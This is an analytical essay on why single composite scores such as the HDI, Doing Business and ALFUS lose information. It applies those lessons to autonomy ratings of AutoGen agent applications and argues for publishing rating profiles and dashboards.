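Without such a test, anyone who builds an autonomy index has to choose its dimensions, weights and formula with little guidance. The economist Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, calls such a composite a mashup index. Its maker can choose any variables and weights, limited only by the available data. Gross domestic product also adds up very different things, but it weights them by market prices, and economists have theory about when prices are suitable weights. A mashup index has no such theory behind it. As an alternative, Ravallion discusses a dashboard, which reports each component separately.

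Most autonomy indices are too new to have much of a track record, so this section uses an older framework for rating robots and two well-known rankings of countries. Critics of the country rankings worked out in detail what the formulas implied.

### ALFUS and its greyed-out index

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology convened a working group on the autonomy of unmanned vehicles, with members mostly from military programmes. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes the state of the group's work after 17 workshops. ALFUS rates a vehicle on three axes. Mission complexity includes time limits and the need to work with other vehicles. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference. Human independence rises as the vehicle does more of its own sensing, planning and acting.

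The group wanted three axes because independence from humans did not seem enough on its own to measure autonomy. A washing machine needs no human help during a wash cycle, but few people would call it highly autonomous.

Each axis has its own set of metrics, such as the share of a mission that the vehicle plans itself. If a vehicle scores m₁, …, m_n on the metrics of one axis, its score on that axis is the weighted average

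(w₁m₁ + … + w_nm_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n).

A paper from April 2007 added another weighted average at the top of the framework, combining the three axis scores into one index. By December of that year, Huang and colleagues called this index "probably an over-simplified index" and greyed it out in their diagram of the framework. They also narrowed "level of autonomy", which had covered all three axes, to human independence. The other two axes now supply the context.

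The group had several reasons to doubt the single number, including overlap between the axes. Every mission takes place in an environment, so a rubble pile can make both the mission and the environment more complex and count twice in the index. The group considered merging these axes but kept them separate, without settling which features belong to which. Members also could not agree on whether a mission becomes less complex when a person helps with it.

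The scales were also unfinished. One metric for human independence is the operator's mental workload, rated low, medium or high. Huang and colleagues leave open whether to judge it by the number of screens an operator handles, the number of mouse clicks, or the share of time the operator can look away. They accept that the steps between levels of autonomy may be unequal and mention a suggestion to space them logarithmically.

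Some vehicles are hard to compare even on one axis. A large ground vehicle can cross wide ditches but not narrow bridges, and the reverse is true of a small one. Huang and colleagues ask which should score higher and lean towards comparing vehicles only within a category, such as one type of vehicle or mission. That would spare raters some of the hardest comparisons, but every category would need its own list.

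Averaging was sometimes the wrong way to combine scores. Mission complexity includes metrics for perception and for tactical behaviour. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings badly cannot carry out complex tactics, however good its planning software is, so Huang and colleagues recommend using the lower of the two scores instead of their average. They don't say which other metrics limit each other in this way, so someone would have to check each pair.

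As for weights, the group had no guidelines, so it allowed only zero, for a metric that does not apply, and one. Yet the report's own example, from a planned software tool, uses a weight of 1.2. A vehicle on a reconnaissance mission has to move to a position at a safe distance. This subtask scores 6 on one metric and 8 on another, and the printed calculation is

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

The weights add up to 2.2, so the weighted average is 15.6 / 2.2, or 7.1. Dividing by the number of metrics instead would turn two perfect scores of 10 into (10 + 12) / 2 = 11, which is off the scale. With weights of one and zero, it would give the same subtask 6 / 2 = 3, as if the subtask had scored 0 on the metric that doesn't apply. The mistake would not change the order of subtasks that share metrics and weights, but ALFUS lets each programme choose its own metrics and weights.

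Huang and colleagues didn't give up on totals entirely. They list three possible vehicle designs, which score (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission, environment and independence. Each design totals 15, but every pair is incomparable because each design beats the other on at least one dimension. They write that whether the sum is informative "remains to be investigated".

An appendix nevertheless scores each axis from 0 to 3 and uses the sum as a level from 0 to 9, with level 10 reserved for the ideal. This assumes, as the appendix acknowledges, that every step on every axis is worth the same. One of the combinations listed for level 6 is 3 + 3 + 0. If the 0 is for human independence, the vehicle is under remote control, yet it ranks above a vehicle that does simple work in a simple place with little human help, which scores 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Many people would expect a scale of autonomy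 to rank the second vehicle higher.

Greying out the overall score removed only the final average. Each axis score is still a composite, with the same open questions about overlap, scales and weights. Separate impact and oversight scores for AutoGen applications would have the same problem. The oversight score would still average three dimensions, so an application with a dashboard but no approval step could score the same as one with an approval step but no logs.

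### The Human Development Index and the price of a year of life

The makers of the HDI kept their single number and changed the formula. Each of the three components (life expectancy, education and income) runs from 0 at a chosen minimum to 1 at a chosen maximum, and income enters as a logarithm, so that an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country. If L, E and Y are the three components, the index was (L + E + Y) / 3 until 2010. Since then it has been the geometric mean,

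HDI = (L × E × Y)^(1/3).

The United Nations Development Programme made the change to end perfect substitution, in which a higher score on one dimension makes up for a lower score on another at a fixed rate. Zambrano (2011), in *An Axiomatization of the Human Development Index*, describes the new index as penalising uneven achievement as well as low achievement.

Any index that rises with both income and life expectancy puts an implicit price on a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated this price for each country. The table compares some of his results with what the arithmetic mean gives for the same data, minimums and maximums:

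| Country | Yearly income per person | Price of a year of life, arithmetic mean | Price of a year of life, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | $18 | $0.51 |
| Liberia | $320 | $33 | $5.51 |
| Qatar | $79,426 | $8,200 | $8,800 |

Under the new formula, a policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives there by a year would have counted as progress in human development. The implied monetary value of a year of life was more than 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high.

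A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. In 2010, life expectancy ran from 20 to 83.2 years and income from $163 to $108,211. With the arithmetic mean, the price of a year is

income × ln(108,211 / 163) / (83.2 − 20),

which is about 10% of income in every country. The geometric mean multiplies this price by Y / L. In Zimbabwe, Y was about 0.012 and L about 0.43, so the price fell to less than 3% of what it would have been. The price falls wherever the income component is lower than the life component, and Ravallion found that the switch lowered it in all but eight of 169 countries.

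Zimbabwe's Y was so small because its income was just above the minimum. That minimum was the lowest income in the data, Zimbabwe's own from 2008. According to Ravallion's paper on mashup indices, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to catch up with the next country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. An income of about $240 would have had the same effect. In 2011 the Development Programme lowered the minimum to $100, a scaling decision that most readers of the index would never notice. Nobody had changed their mind about the value of life, but with Zimbabwe's other figures unchanged, the lower minimum raises the implied price of an extra year of life from about $0.50 to about $3.70.

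Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the new formula in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argues that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning the conditions people have for leading lives they value, and not welfare. Extra income does a lot for capabilities in a poor country, where it buys food and shelter, but very little in a rich one, so the price of a year of life looks enormous in rich countries. He also defends imperfect substitution, using the example that a country that has just gone through an HIV epidemic should care more about improving health than it did before, which the old formula could not express.

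The first argument explains part of the gap. Because the index uses the logarithm of income, the price it implies for an extra year of life is proportional to income, which accounts for a factor of about 450 between Qatar and Zimbabwe. But the old index used the logarithm too. The remaining factor of almost 40 comes from the geometric mean, a point Ravallion makes more generally in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*. The weight on longevity itself had fallen in poor countries.

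The HIV example supports imperfect substitution in general, but not the way the formula applied it. Zimbabwe had the fourth-lowest life expectancy of any country, so by Rodríguez's reasoning the index should have weighted health heavily there. Instead, the index gave most of the weight to income, because Zimbabwe's income was even closer to its minimum.

Ravallion also accuses Rodríguez of inconsistency for rejecting the calculation of trade-offs while criticising the old index for having constant ones. This seems right, because anyone who prefers one degree of substitution to another has a view about trade-offs. Rodríguez has a stronger practical point, which is that the new formula hardly changed the overall results. The average HDI of sub-Saharan Africa was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and 64.1% under the old one.

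The new index's valuation of schooling, like that of longevity, was questionable. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, finds that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. He proposes using a formula by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each component to a power between 0 and 1 and averages the results. This formula also makes the components imperfect substitutes, but the value it gives to a year of life varies less. Ravallion's version no longer takes the logarithm of income.

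Most countries rank much the same on both indices, which have a correlation of 0.98, but some move a long way. Qatar rises from 38th to 3rd, and New Zealand falls from 3rd to 18th. The missing logarithm helps explain this, because Qatar's very high income counts for much more without it. Rodríguez had objected that Ravallion gave no ethical reason for leaving it out.

Zambrano (2011), in *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, compares the rankings of the official Human Development Index (HDI) and the Chakravarty indices, and concludes that where they differ, the HDI's rankings arguably fit the idea of human development better. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* presents this result as a paradox because the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs but the HDI has more sensible rankings. It proposes identifying the assumption behind each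 fault, removing both assumptions, and asking the public what the trade-offs should be.

The two tests can disagree because a trade-off describes small changes around one country's position, while a ranking compares countries that may be far apart. An index maker who checks only whether the right cases rank highest can miss absurd trade-offs, and fixing the trade-offs can make the ranking worse.

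Both checks can be done on an autonomy index before it is published. Suppose an index is the geometric mean of the share of actions an agent takes without approval and the share of its tasks that it sets itself. An agent that takes 2% of its actions without approval and sets half of its own tasks has an index of √(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1. If its developer raises the first share to 3%, the second can fall to a third without changing the index, since √(0.03 × 1/3) is also 0.1. Anyone who proposes this index should be willing to defend treating those two changes as equivalent.

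### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. It covered ten topics, including starting a business, getting a building permit and paying taxes. In the version that Ravallion examined in his paper on mashup indices, the formula was the average of a country's ranks on the ten topics,

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) / 10,

and the Bank then ranked 183 countries by this average.

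Averaging ranks makes the trade-offs almost impossible to see. A country gains only by overtaking others, so the value of an improvement depends on how many countries are just ahead of it. Cutting company registration from 12 days to 10 might move a country past thirty others, while cutting it from 90 days to 60 might move it past none. A country's average rank can also worsen because other countries reform. Starting with the 2015 edition, the Bank instead ranked countries by their average score, on a scale from 0 for the worst performance to 100 for the best, so the size of an improvement counted. The ten topics kept equal weights.

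Ravallion's other criticisms concern the data and the precision of the ranks. An evaluation by the Bank in 2008 had found 2,200 changes to the data originally posted in 2007, and the revisions moved 48 countries by ten places or more. The economists Høyland, Moene and Willumsen estimated how uncertain the ranks were. Ravallion reports some of their results:

| Country | Published rank | 95% interval for the true rank |
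|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 18 | 11 to 59 |
| Saudi Arabia | 23 | 12 to 63 |
| Mauritius | 27 | 16 to 77 |

The index separated the best countries from the worst, but it could not separate most of those in between from one another. Høyland and colleagues recommended publishing a few broad groups of countries instead of exact ranks.

Doing Business also mainly measured written rules. Ravallion cites a study of Africa that found virtually no correlation between countries' official policies and what small firms reported experiencing, partly because firms made private deals to get around the rules. Cihon and colleagues' inspection of source code has a similar limitation.

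Rules on paper are also easy to change. A cabinet minister from a developing country told Ravallion that the president had ordered quick action on the country's low rank. The minister picked a few indicators and made some fairly simple legal changes, which improved the rank markedly without any falsification, but admitted that the country's development was unlikely to benefit. The developer of an AutoGen application could similarly cap the interaction between its agents at a million rounds. The cap would never take effect, but it would lower the orchestration rating from 3 to 2 under Cihon and colleagues' criterion.

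### Altered data

The Bank stopped publishing Doing Business in August 2020 because of irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. In December 2020, after a review in which its internal auditors took part, it published corrections for four countries:

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
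| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Bank's board then had the law firm WilmerHale investigate the changes. WilmerHale reported in September 2021 that, under pressure from the offices of the Bank's president and its chief executive, staff had altered China's figures for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. When the changes were made, the Bank was negotiating a capital increase and needed China's support. WilmerHale also found that staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition so that Jordan would not head the list of most improved countries. The former chief executive, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role. The Fund's board reviewed the matter, found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her in her job. The Bank ended Doing Business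 in the same month as WilmerHale's report.

These were faults of conduct that a better formula would not have prevented. People under pressure can also falsify a dashboard or a thermometer reading. The remedies are independent raters, a record of every change to the data, and protection for staff who object. The wide intervals around the ranks and the reliance on written rules would have remained even if everyone had behaved perfectly.

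The two kinds of fault are harder to tell apart when someone changes the method. WilmerHale reported that staff tried other ways of raising China's rank, such as including data from Hong Kong, before they altered individual figures. A statistician might propose such a change for good reasons. The maker of a mashup index has so many free choices that a change made to please someone can look like an ordinary revision. Such a change is easier to recognise if the maker sets the weights and coverage for agreed reasons before seeing the results.

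The single rank also gave people more reason to interfere, because a government under pressure to reform has an incentive to put pressure on the people who compile the rank. The Bank had recommended the rank on its website as "easily understood by politicians, journalists and development experts" and said that it therefore created pressure for reform. Alkire writes in *Measures of Human Development* that many institutions build indices to attract attention, expose poor performance and encourage change.

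The alterations raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, which was enough to move it seven places because so many countries had similar scores. A difference of seven places is small compared with the intervals that Høyland and colleagues had estimated, so it was weak evidence about the ease of doing business in China, but it mattered politically. Because all ten topics fed into one rank, someone who wanted to raise it could look for favourable changes in any of them. In a dashboard, altering the figures for taxes would have improved only the score for taxes.

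An autonomy index would face similar pressure if a regulator required a licence for every agent above a certain score. Developers just above the threshold would have a strong interest in getting their scores lowered slightly, and raters could do this by adjusting any of many dimensions. Feng and colleagues' proposed autonomy certificate would also attach consequences to a single level, so the independence of the certifying body would matter as much as the definition of the levels.

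### B-READY and the dashboard

The Bank's successor to Doing Business is B-READY (Business Ready). Its first edition appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It rates ten topics under three pillars: the quality of regulation, the public services that help firms comply, and how efficiently the two work in practice. The third pillar relies partly on surveys of firms, which addresses the complaint that Doing Business mainly measured rules on paper.

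Each economy gets 30 scores from 0 to 100, one for each topic under each pillar. A topic's overall score is the average of its three pillar scores, and a pillar's overall score is the average of its ten topic scores. The Bank publishes these thirteen averages but does not combine them into a single score or rank.

A journalist can still compute an overall ranking of the economies in a few minutes. Averaging the three pillar scores gives the same result as averaging the ten topic scores, since both are averages of the same 30 numbers. The Bank's decision not to publish an overall rank does have some effect, because governments have no official rank to dispute or bargain over. But B-READY is only partly a dashboard, because its published scores are themselves composites, as in ALFUS. Within a pillar score, good customs procedures can make up for slow courts, at a rate fixed by equal weights.

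Ravallion argues for looking at the components mainly because people usually act on them one at a time. Suppose a government can give each district either cash payments or better public services. Some districts have low incomes but good services, and others have higher incomes but poor services. An index that combines the two kinds of poverty can't show which kind of help each district needs, so a government that relies on it will give some districts the wrong kind.

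The same mistake is easy to make with the AutoGen totals. GPT-Academic totals 12 and AutoTx 11, so a company that had time to add an approval step to only one of them, and chose by total, would pick GPT-Academic, which already consults its user at every step. AutoTx would go on acting without ever asking. The human-in-the-loop ratings, 1 for GPT-Academic and 3 for AutoTx, show that AutoTx needs the approval step more. To decide which application to move into a container, the company would need the environment ratings, which are 3 for GPT-Academic and 2 for AutoTx.

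## What a single number discards, and when the loss is acceptable

GPT-Academic and AutoTx have different totals, so a reader can at least see that they differ. Agents with the same total can differ just as much without any sign of it. Five dimensions with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles, but the total has only 11 possible values, and some of them cover many more profiles than others:

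| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of profiles | 1 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 51 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 1 |

Only one profile gives a total of 5 and only one gives 15, but 51 profiles give a total of 10. Any two different profiles with the same total are incomparable, meaning that each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. If one scored at least as high as the other on every dimension, its total would be higher.

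Information theory measures such a loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on, learning the result gives on average

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits. If all 243 profiles are equally likely, an agent's profile carries log₂ 243, or about 7.9 bits, and its total carries about 2.9. Someone who knows only the total would need the answers to about five more well-chosen questions to work out the profile.

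Real profiles are not equally likely. For an application drawn at random from the ten built on AutoGen, the profile carries 2.9 bits of information and the total carries 1.7. The loss is smaller here mainly because there are only ten applications to tell apart.

A single number can in principle preserve an agent's level on every dimension. If the levels are coded 0, 1 and 2 and the five dimensions are weighted 81, 27, 9, 3 and 1, every profile gets its own number from 0 to 242. But this index ranks agents by the first dimension and uses the others only to break ties. Slightly unequal weights would also keep the profiles distinct if the publisher printed enough decimal places, though few readers would decode them. In practice, people look at how high or low a score is, so agents with similar scores look alike even when their profiles differ.

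Health researchers know this problem well. The EQ-5D-3L, a widely used questionnaire, asks people about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, with three levels of problems for each. It therefore also has 243 profiles, which researchers write as five digits, with 1 for no problems and 3 for the worst level. Devlin (2020), in *Methods for Analysing and Reporting EQ-5D Data*, compares three profiles that add up to 10, using values based on the preferences of the Dutch public. On this scale, 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead:

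| Profile | State of health | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 22222 | Some problems on every dimension | 0.569 |
| 33211 | Confined to bed and unable to care for oneself, but no pain or anxiety | 0.350 |
| 11233 | Walks and washes without help, but has extreme pain and anxiety | 0.009 |

A newer version of the questionnaire has five levels, but the extra levels do not solve the problem. Of its 3,125 profiles, 381 add up to 15, and their values in England range from 0.179 to 0.628. The average value is 0.595 for profiles that add up to 12 and 0.189 for those that add up to 18, so some profiles with a total of 15 are valued as better health than the average profile with 12, and others as worse health than the average profile with 18. Devlin concludes that it is wrong to treat the total even as an ordinal scale of health.

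### Four applications that total 11

Composio, Dream Team, AutoTx and h2oGPT all total 11. Their profiles, written in the same way as those in the health questionnaire, give different answers to three questions that a supervisor might ask:

| Application | Profile | Runs code on an unprotected machine? | Never consults its user? | Only keeps logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composio | 33131 | Yes | Yes | No |
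| Dream Team | 32231 | No | Yes | No |
| AutoTx | 22232 | No | Yes | Yes |
| h2oGPT | 33221 | Yes | No | No |

A yes to the first question is a reason to put the application in a container, a yes to the second to add an approval step, and a yes to the third to add a dashboard. Each of the four applications therefore needs different safeguards. For example, Composio needs a container and an approval step, while AutoTx already runs in a container and needs an approval step and a dashboard.

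The difference between Composio and AutoTx matters most for security. AutoGen runs code in a container by default, but Cihon and colleagues found that Composio consistently overrides this default. Composio can therefore do anything software can do directly on its host machine, while AutoTx's container protects its host. Someone setting security measures before running the two applications could base them on the applications' profiles, but not on a total of 11.

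### When a number is enough for a decision

Whether losing information matters depends on how the information will be used. Devlin notes that measures based on Shannon's formula, like the one above, have no relation to the meaning or clinical relevance of the answers. Losing a single bit can ruin one decision even though losing five may make no difference to another.

A number is enough for a decision if someone who knew the agents' profiles would always treat agents with the same number alike. Let I(x) be the index of profile x, and d(x) the action that a person who knows the profile would choose. The condition is that, for all profiles x and y that can occur,

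if I(x) = I(y), then d(x) = d(y).

The total fails this test for the decision about containers, because Composio and AutoTx have the same total but need different treatment. It happens to pass among the other six applications, where all five that total 12 or 13 run code on an unprotected machine and GraphRag_Ollama, which totals 7, does not.

The test resembles an idea that the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in the 1920s. A summary of data is *sufficient* for an unknown quantity if the rest of the data contain no further information about that quantity. For example, someone who tosses a coin ten times to find out whether it is biased needs to record only the number of heads. The order of the results adds nothing, provided that the tosses are independent and the coin's bias stays the same. But the order matters to someone who suspects that a cheat swapped the coin halfway through. A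 summary is therefore sufficient only for a particular question and under particular assumptions.

In the Rasch model, an item-response model in which every question has the same slope, the number of correct answers is a sufficient statistic in Fisher's sense, meaning that it contains all the information in the answers about a person's ability. This result assumes that a single ability causes all the answers. Without such a latent variable behind the autonomy ratings, their total can't be sufficient in this sense, but it may still be enough for a decision.

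In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by how well they serve decision-makers. He counted one source as at least as informative as another if every decision-maker could do at least as well with it, whatever their goals and prior beliefs. He proved that this holds exactly when someone could reproduce the second source's results from the first's, perhaps by adding random noise, without learning anything more about the case.

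Anyone who has the profile of ratings can compute the total, so the profile is at least as informative. Nobody can recover the profile from a total of 10, so the total is worse for some decisions. Two indices can also be incomparable in Blackwell's sense, meaning that neither is at least as informative as the other. For instance, a reader cannot tell from a total of 10 whether the highest rating is 2 or 3, or work out the total from the highest rating alone.

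The loss can be measured in days of work. Suppose that an engineer needs a day to inspect and isolate an application, and that leaving an exposed application alone leads to five days of repairs on average. With the profiles of the four applications whose scores total 11, the engineer works only on Composio and h2oGPT, which takes two days. With only the total, the engineer has to treat all four alike. Working on all of them takes four days, and ignoring them leads to ten days of repairs on average. The profiles therefore save two days of work. Blackwell's comparison assumes that using information takes no effort, but if each profile took half a day to read and understand, the saving would disappear.

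A single number can pass the test because few profiles occur or because the decision needs little information. When it fails, the resulting mistakes may still be easy to correct. A single number is therefore defensible in five situations, each with limits.

### Profiles that form a chain

If the profiles form a chain, as on a Guttman scale, the total identifies the profile and can replace it in any decision. Suppose a coding agent has three modes. In the first it asks before every command, in the second it asks only before leaving its container, and in the third it never asks. If each mode permits everything the previous one does and nothing else differs, one number is enough to identify the mode.

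The main objection is that a chain lasts only until an agent appears that doesn't fit. AutoGen Studio, AutoTx and GraphRag_Ollama form a chain with totals of 13, 11 and 7. Adding Letta breaks it, because Letta also totals 13 but has a different profile from AutoGen Studio. Names for the modes would also work as well as numbers, and readers would not infer from them that the gap between 13 and 11 is half the gap between 11 and 7.

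### Rankings that hold under all reasonable choices

A single number is enough for decisions that need only an order, such as which agents to review first, if all reasonable weights and codings give the same order. GraphRag_Ollama's last place nearly meets this condition. When all dimensions share a coding and each has between 10% and 30% of the weight, GraphRag_Ollama comes last as long as the step from the lower to the middle level is less than four times the step from the middle to the higher level. A company that can supervise only nine of the ten applications could use the total to decide which one to leave out.

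But an index also ranks pairs that do not meet the condition. The same totals put GPT-Academic above Composio, and this order can reverse within the same limits on the weights. Readers can't tell which comparisons are secure unless the publisher marks them. People may also disagree about which choices are reasonable. If each dimension may have its own coding, even GraphRag_Ollama's last place is not secure.

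da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend the simplest transparent rule where rankings are stable. Where they are not, the developers of an index should ask whether a single composite is justified at all. Paruolo and colleagues likewise suggest not combining groups of indicators that have important trade-offs between them. AutoGen's dimensions may be such a case, since observability tends to run against the others.

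### One decision with known trade-offs

A single number can also be enough when it reflects exactly the trade-offs that a particular decision requires. The best-developed example is the use of EQ-5D values to decide which treatments a public health service should pay for. Researchers ask members of the public how they would trade length of life against quality of life, and use the answers to work out how much each kind of health problem lowers the value.

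Devlin shows how this works in the United Kingdom for the profile 21232, which includes extreme pain. Starting from 1, the formula subtracts 0.386 for pain, 0.071 for anxiety, 0.069 for mobility and 0.036 for usual activities. It subtracts another 0.081 for having any problem at all and another 0.269 for having one at the worst level, which leaves a value of 0.088. The formula is not a plain weighted sum, because a single rating at the worst level on any dimension is enough to trigger the 0.269 deduction.

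Multiplying a state's value by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years with the profile 21232 count as 0.88 QALYs. An agency can then compare treatments for different illnesses by their cost per QALY gained. Two states with the same value count equally because the agency has decided that the public's preferences should determine how much weight each state gets. Devlin advises against using these values for purposes that lack this rationale. To describe a population's health, for example, it may be better to report the profiles.

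Even here, the number depends on whose preferences researchers collect, when and how. The British values for the three-level questionnaire come from a 1993 survey. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, planned to replace them with new values for the five-level version. NICE's *Better data for better decisions* says such values reflect "what society considers important" about quality of life.

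Before making the change, NICE commissioned a study of 39 earlier decisions to see how the new values would have affected them:

| Type of medicine | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other medicines that do not extend life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The medicines in the last row, which include treatments for migraine and psoriasis, work as well as before. They look much less cost-effective only because the trade-offs changed. NICE cautions that this row is based on just 11 estimates and that the gains were mostly very small, so a modest price cut could offset much of the change. It does not expect a significant loss of access to these treatments, though it acknowledges that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off. The ABPI,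 which represents drug companies, reported in August 2026 that the change had been made (*NICE has updated how it values quality of life*), and it wants the effects monitored closely.

Nobody has comparable trade-offs for autonomy, but someone could find them for a narrower purpose. An insurer that knew the expected cost of claims for each profile could set premiums from that figure alone. The figure would measure expected claims, not autonomy, and a supervisor deciding where to add an approval step would learn little from it.

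### Screening for closer study

An index used for screening only has to pick out the agents that deserve a closer look. Agents with the same score can be treated the same way at first, even if their profiles differ, because someone will read the profiles before taking any consequential action.

Doctors and midwives have long used such a screen, the Apgar score, for newborns. It rates heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and adds up the ratings, so there are 243 possible profiles but only 11 totals, as with the AutoGen ratings. According to *The determinants of 5th minute low Apgar score among newborns*, a total below 7 at five minutes means staff should keep monitoring the baby and repeat the assessment every five minutes, for up to 20 minutes after birth.

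The Apgar total predicts survival well. *Apgar score and neonatal mortality in China* reports that 0.05% of babies with totals of 7 to 10 at both one and five minutes died within 28 days, compared with about 8% of those who scored 4 to 6 both times and about 47% of those who scored 3 or lower both times.

A cut-off still hides differences among the cases that pass. *Association between Apgar scores of 7 to 9 and neonatal mortality* compared full-term babies born in Sweden whose totals were in the normal range. Compared with babies who had a total of 10 at ten minutes, the odds of death were about 5 times as high for those with a total of 9 and about 30 times as high for those with a total of 7. Such deaths are rare, so the cut-off remains useful, but babies in the normal range face quite different risks.

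The Apgar total also loses less information because the five signs tend to fail together. A baby without a heartbeat will not be breathing and moving normally, so a heart rate score of 0 will not occur with a total of 8, even though the scoring allows it. An agent, however, can have the highest rating for both actions and environment and the lowest for everything else, for a total of 9. Agents with the highest rating for both can run code on an unprotected machine. To catch all of them, a screen based on the total must flag every total of 9 or more. That covers 192 of the 243 possible profiles, although only 27 have the dangerous combination.

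This screen would flag nine of the ten AutoGen applications, and seven of those nine have the combination. The two unnecessary reviews would add little work, but anyone who has the profiles could avoid them by checking the two relevant ratings directly.

### One system over time

A single number can also show the direction of change in one system, provided that the profile appears beside it so readers can see why the number changed. Tracking one system avoids some difficult comparisons, such as those between a platform and a finished application.

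Health researchers track patients in this way, and sort changes by dominance. If a patient's profiles before and after treatment are incomparable, the change is mixed. *EQ-5D-3L and quality of life in total knee arthroplasty (TKA) patients* gives the shares for patients after a knee replacement:

| Change since before surgery | First 10 months | 11 to 22 months |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 76% | 85% |
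| Worsened | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| No change | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Mixed | 7.8% | 5.5% |

For most of these patients, any index that responds to every dimension would show the right direction. Devlin similarly reports that 82% of hip replacement patients improved and fewer than 10% had a mixed change. The total can hide a mixed change. A knee patient whose profile changes from 21321 to 22221 has less trouble with usual activities and more with self-care, but the total stays at 9.

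Mixed changes may be more common for agents, because developers can deliberately trade one freedom for another. Suppose GPT-Academic's developer lets it consult its user only about when to stop, instead of at every step, and adds a dashboard. The human-in-the-loop rating rises from 1 to 2 and the observability rating falls from 2 to 1, so the total stays at 12. Reporting "mixed change" would be more accurate than reporting no change. The four categories also show the direction in the other cases, without any weights or codes. The number adds only the size of the change, which depends on both.

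### The case for publishing an index anyway

Many supporters of composite indices accept these limits but defend the indices on practical grounds. Paruolo and colleagues say indices are perhaps the kind of statistics that the public and the media know best. They also think indices let people with different values express them publicly. For example, someone who objects to judging countries by income alone can publish an index that includes health and education, and others can then argue about it.

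A related argument is that a formula makes trade-offs visible. A manager who uses five ratings to decide which agent needs the most supervision also weighs the dimensions against each other, but doesn't record how and may weigh them differently each time. Ravallion could calculate the value that the Human Development Index implicitly placed on a year of life only because its formula was public. Paruolo and colleagues quote a 2009 report by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others that lists explicit weights among the strengths of such indices. The same passage adds that the people who build these indices seldom state or justify the normative implications of the weights.

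A single score can also draw attention to the wrong thing. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index rated how well 195 countries were prepared for an epidemic, condensing 140 questions into six categories and then into one score out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2020), in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, note that the total carries the most weight in political discussion. In February 2020, President Trump cited the index as evidence that the country was ready for Covid-19, saying "we're rated No. 1". By June, both countries were among the worst hit.

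This is only partly evidence against aggregation. Kaiser and colleagues compared the ranking with deaths per million people, which also depend on what governments did after the pandemic began. They add that the six category rankings do not look much closer to what happened than the overall ranking does. Publishing only the category scores would have avoided misleadingly ranking the United States first overall, but the categories would have predicted outcomes no better.

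The obvious reply to the practical arguments for a single score is to publish a dashboard. A dashboard can draw attention to the subject and show where an agent stands on each dimension, without the false precision of an overall score. People who need to make trade-offs can choose and publish weights for their own decision. According to da Silva Vieira and colleagues, a United Nations expert group on measuring progress beyond gross domestic product took roughly this approach in 2026. It proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators and no composite index, though it also recommended work on a few headline indicators and aggregates. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues argue that a headline number should summarise a dashboard, not replace it.

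A headline number is easier to justify for 31 indicators than for five. Few people can take in 31 figures for each country, but a profile such as 33131 is hardly longer than a total of 11. Once readers learn the order of the dimensions, they can quickly see from the profile that Composio runs code without protection and never asks. With twelve or more dimensions, a summary saves more effort but also discards more.

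### What to publish with an index

Anyone who publishes an autonomy index should give readers enough to recalculate it and to tell whether it suits their purpose. An entry for Composio could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Profile | Actions 3, environment 3, orchestration 1, human-in-the-loop 3, observability 1 |
| Coding | Lower = 1, middle = 2, higher = 3; equal steps are an assumption |
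| Weights | Equal for all five dimensions, for lack of agreed trade-offs |
| Rule | Sum, so a high rating fully makes up for a low one |
| Result | 11 out of 15; joint sixth of ten |
| Range of ranks | Sixth to ninth under the alternatives listed |
| Intended use | Deciding which applications to review first, not which safeguards they need |

The range covers five ways of computing the index. Three add the ratings with equal weights, coded as 1, 2, 3; 1, 2, 4; or 1, 3, 4. The fourth weights impact and oversight equally, rather than the five dimensions, and the fifth multiplies the ratings. AutoTx's rank ranges from fifth to ninth, while GraphRag_Ollama is always last.

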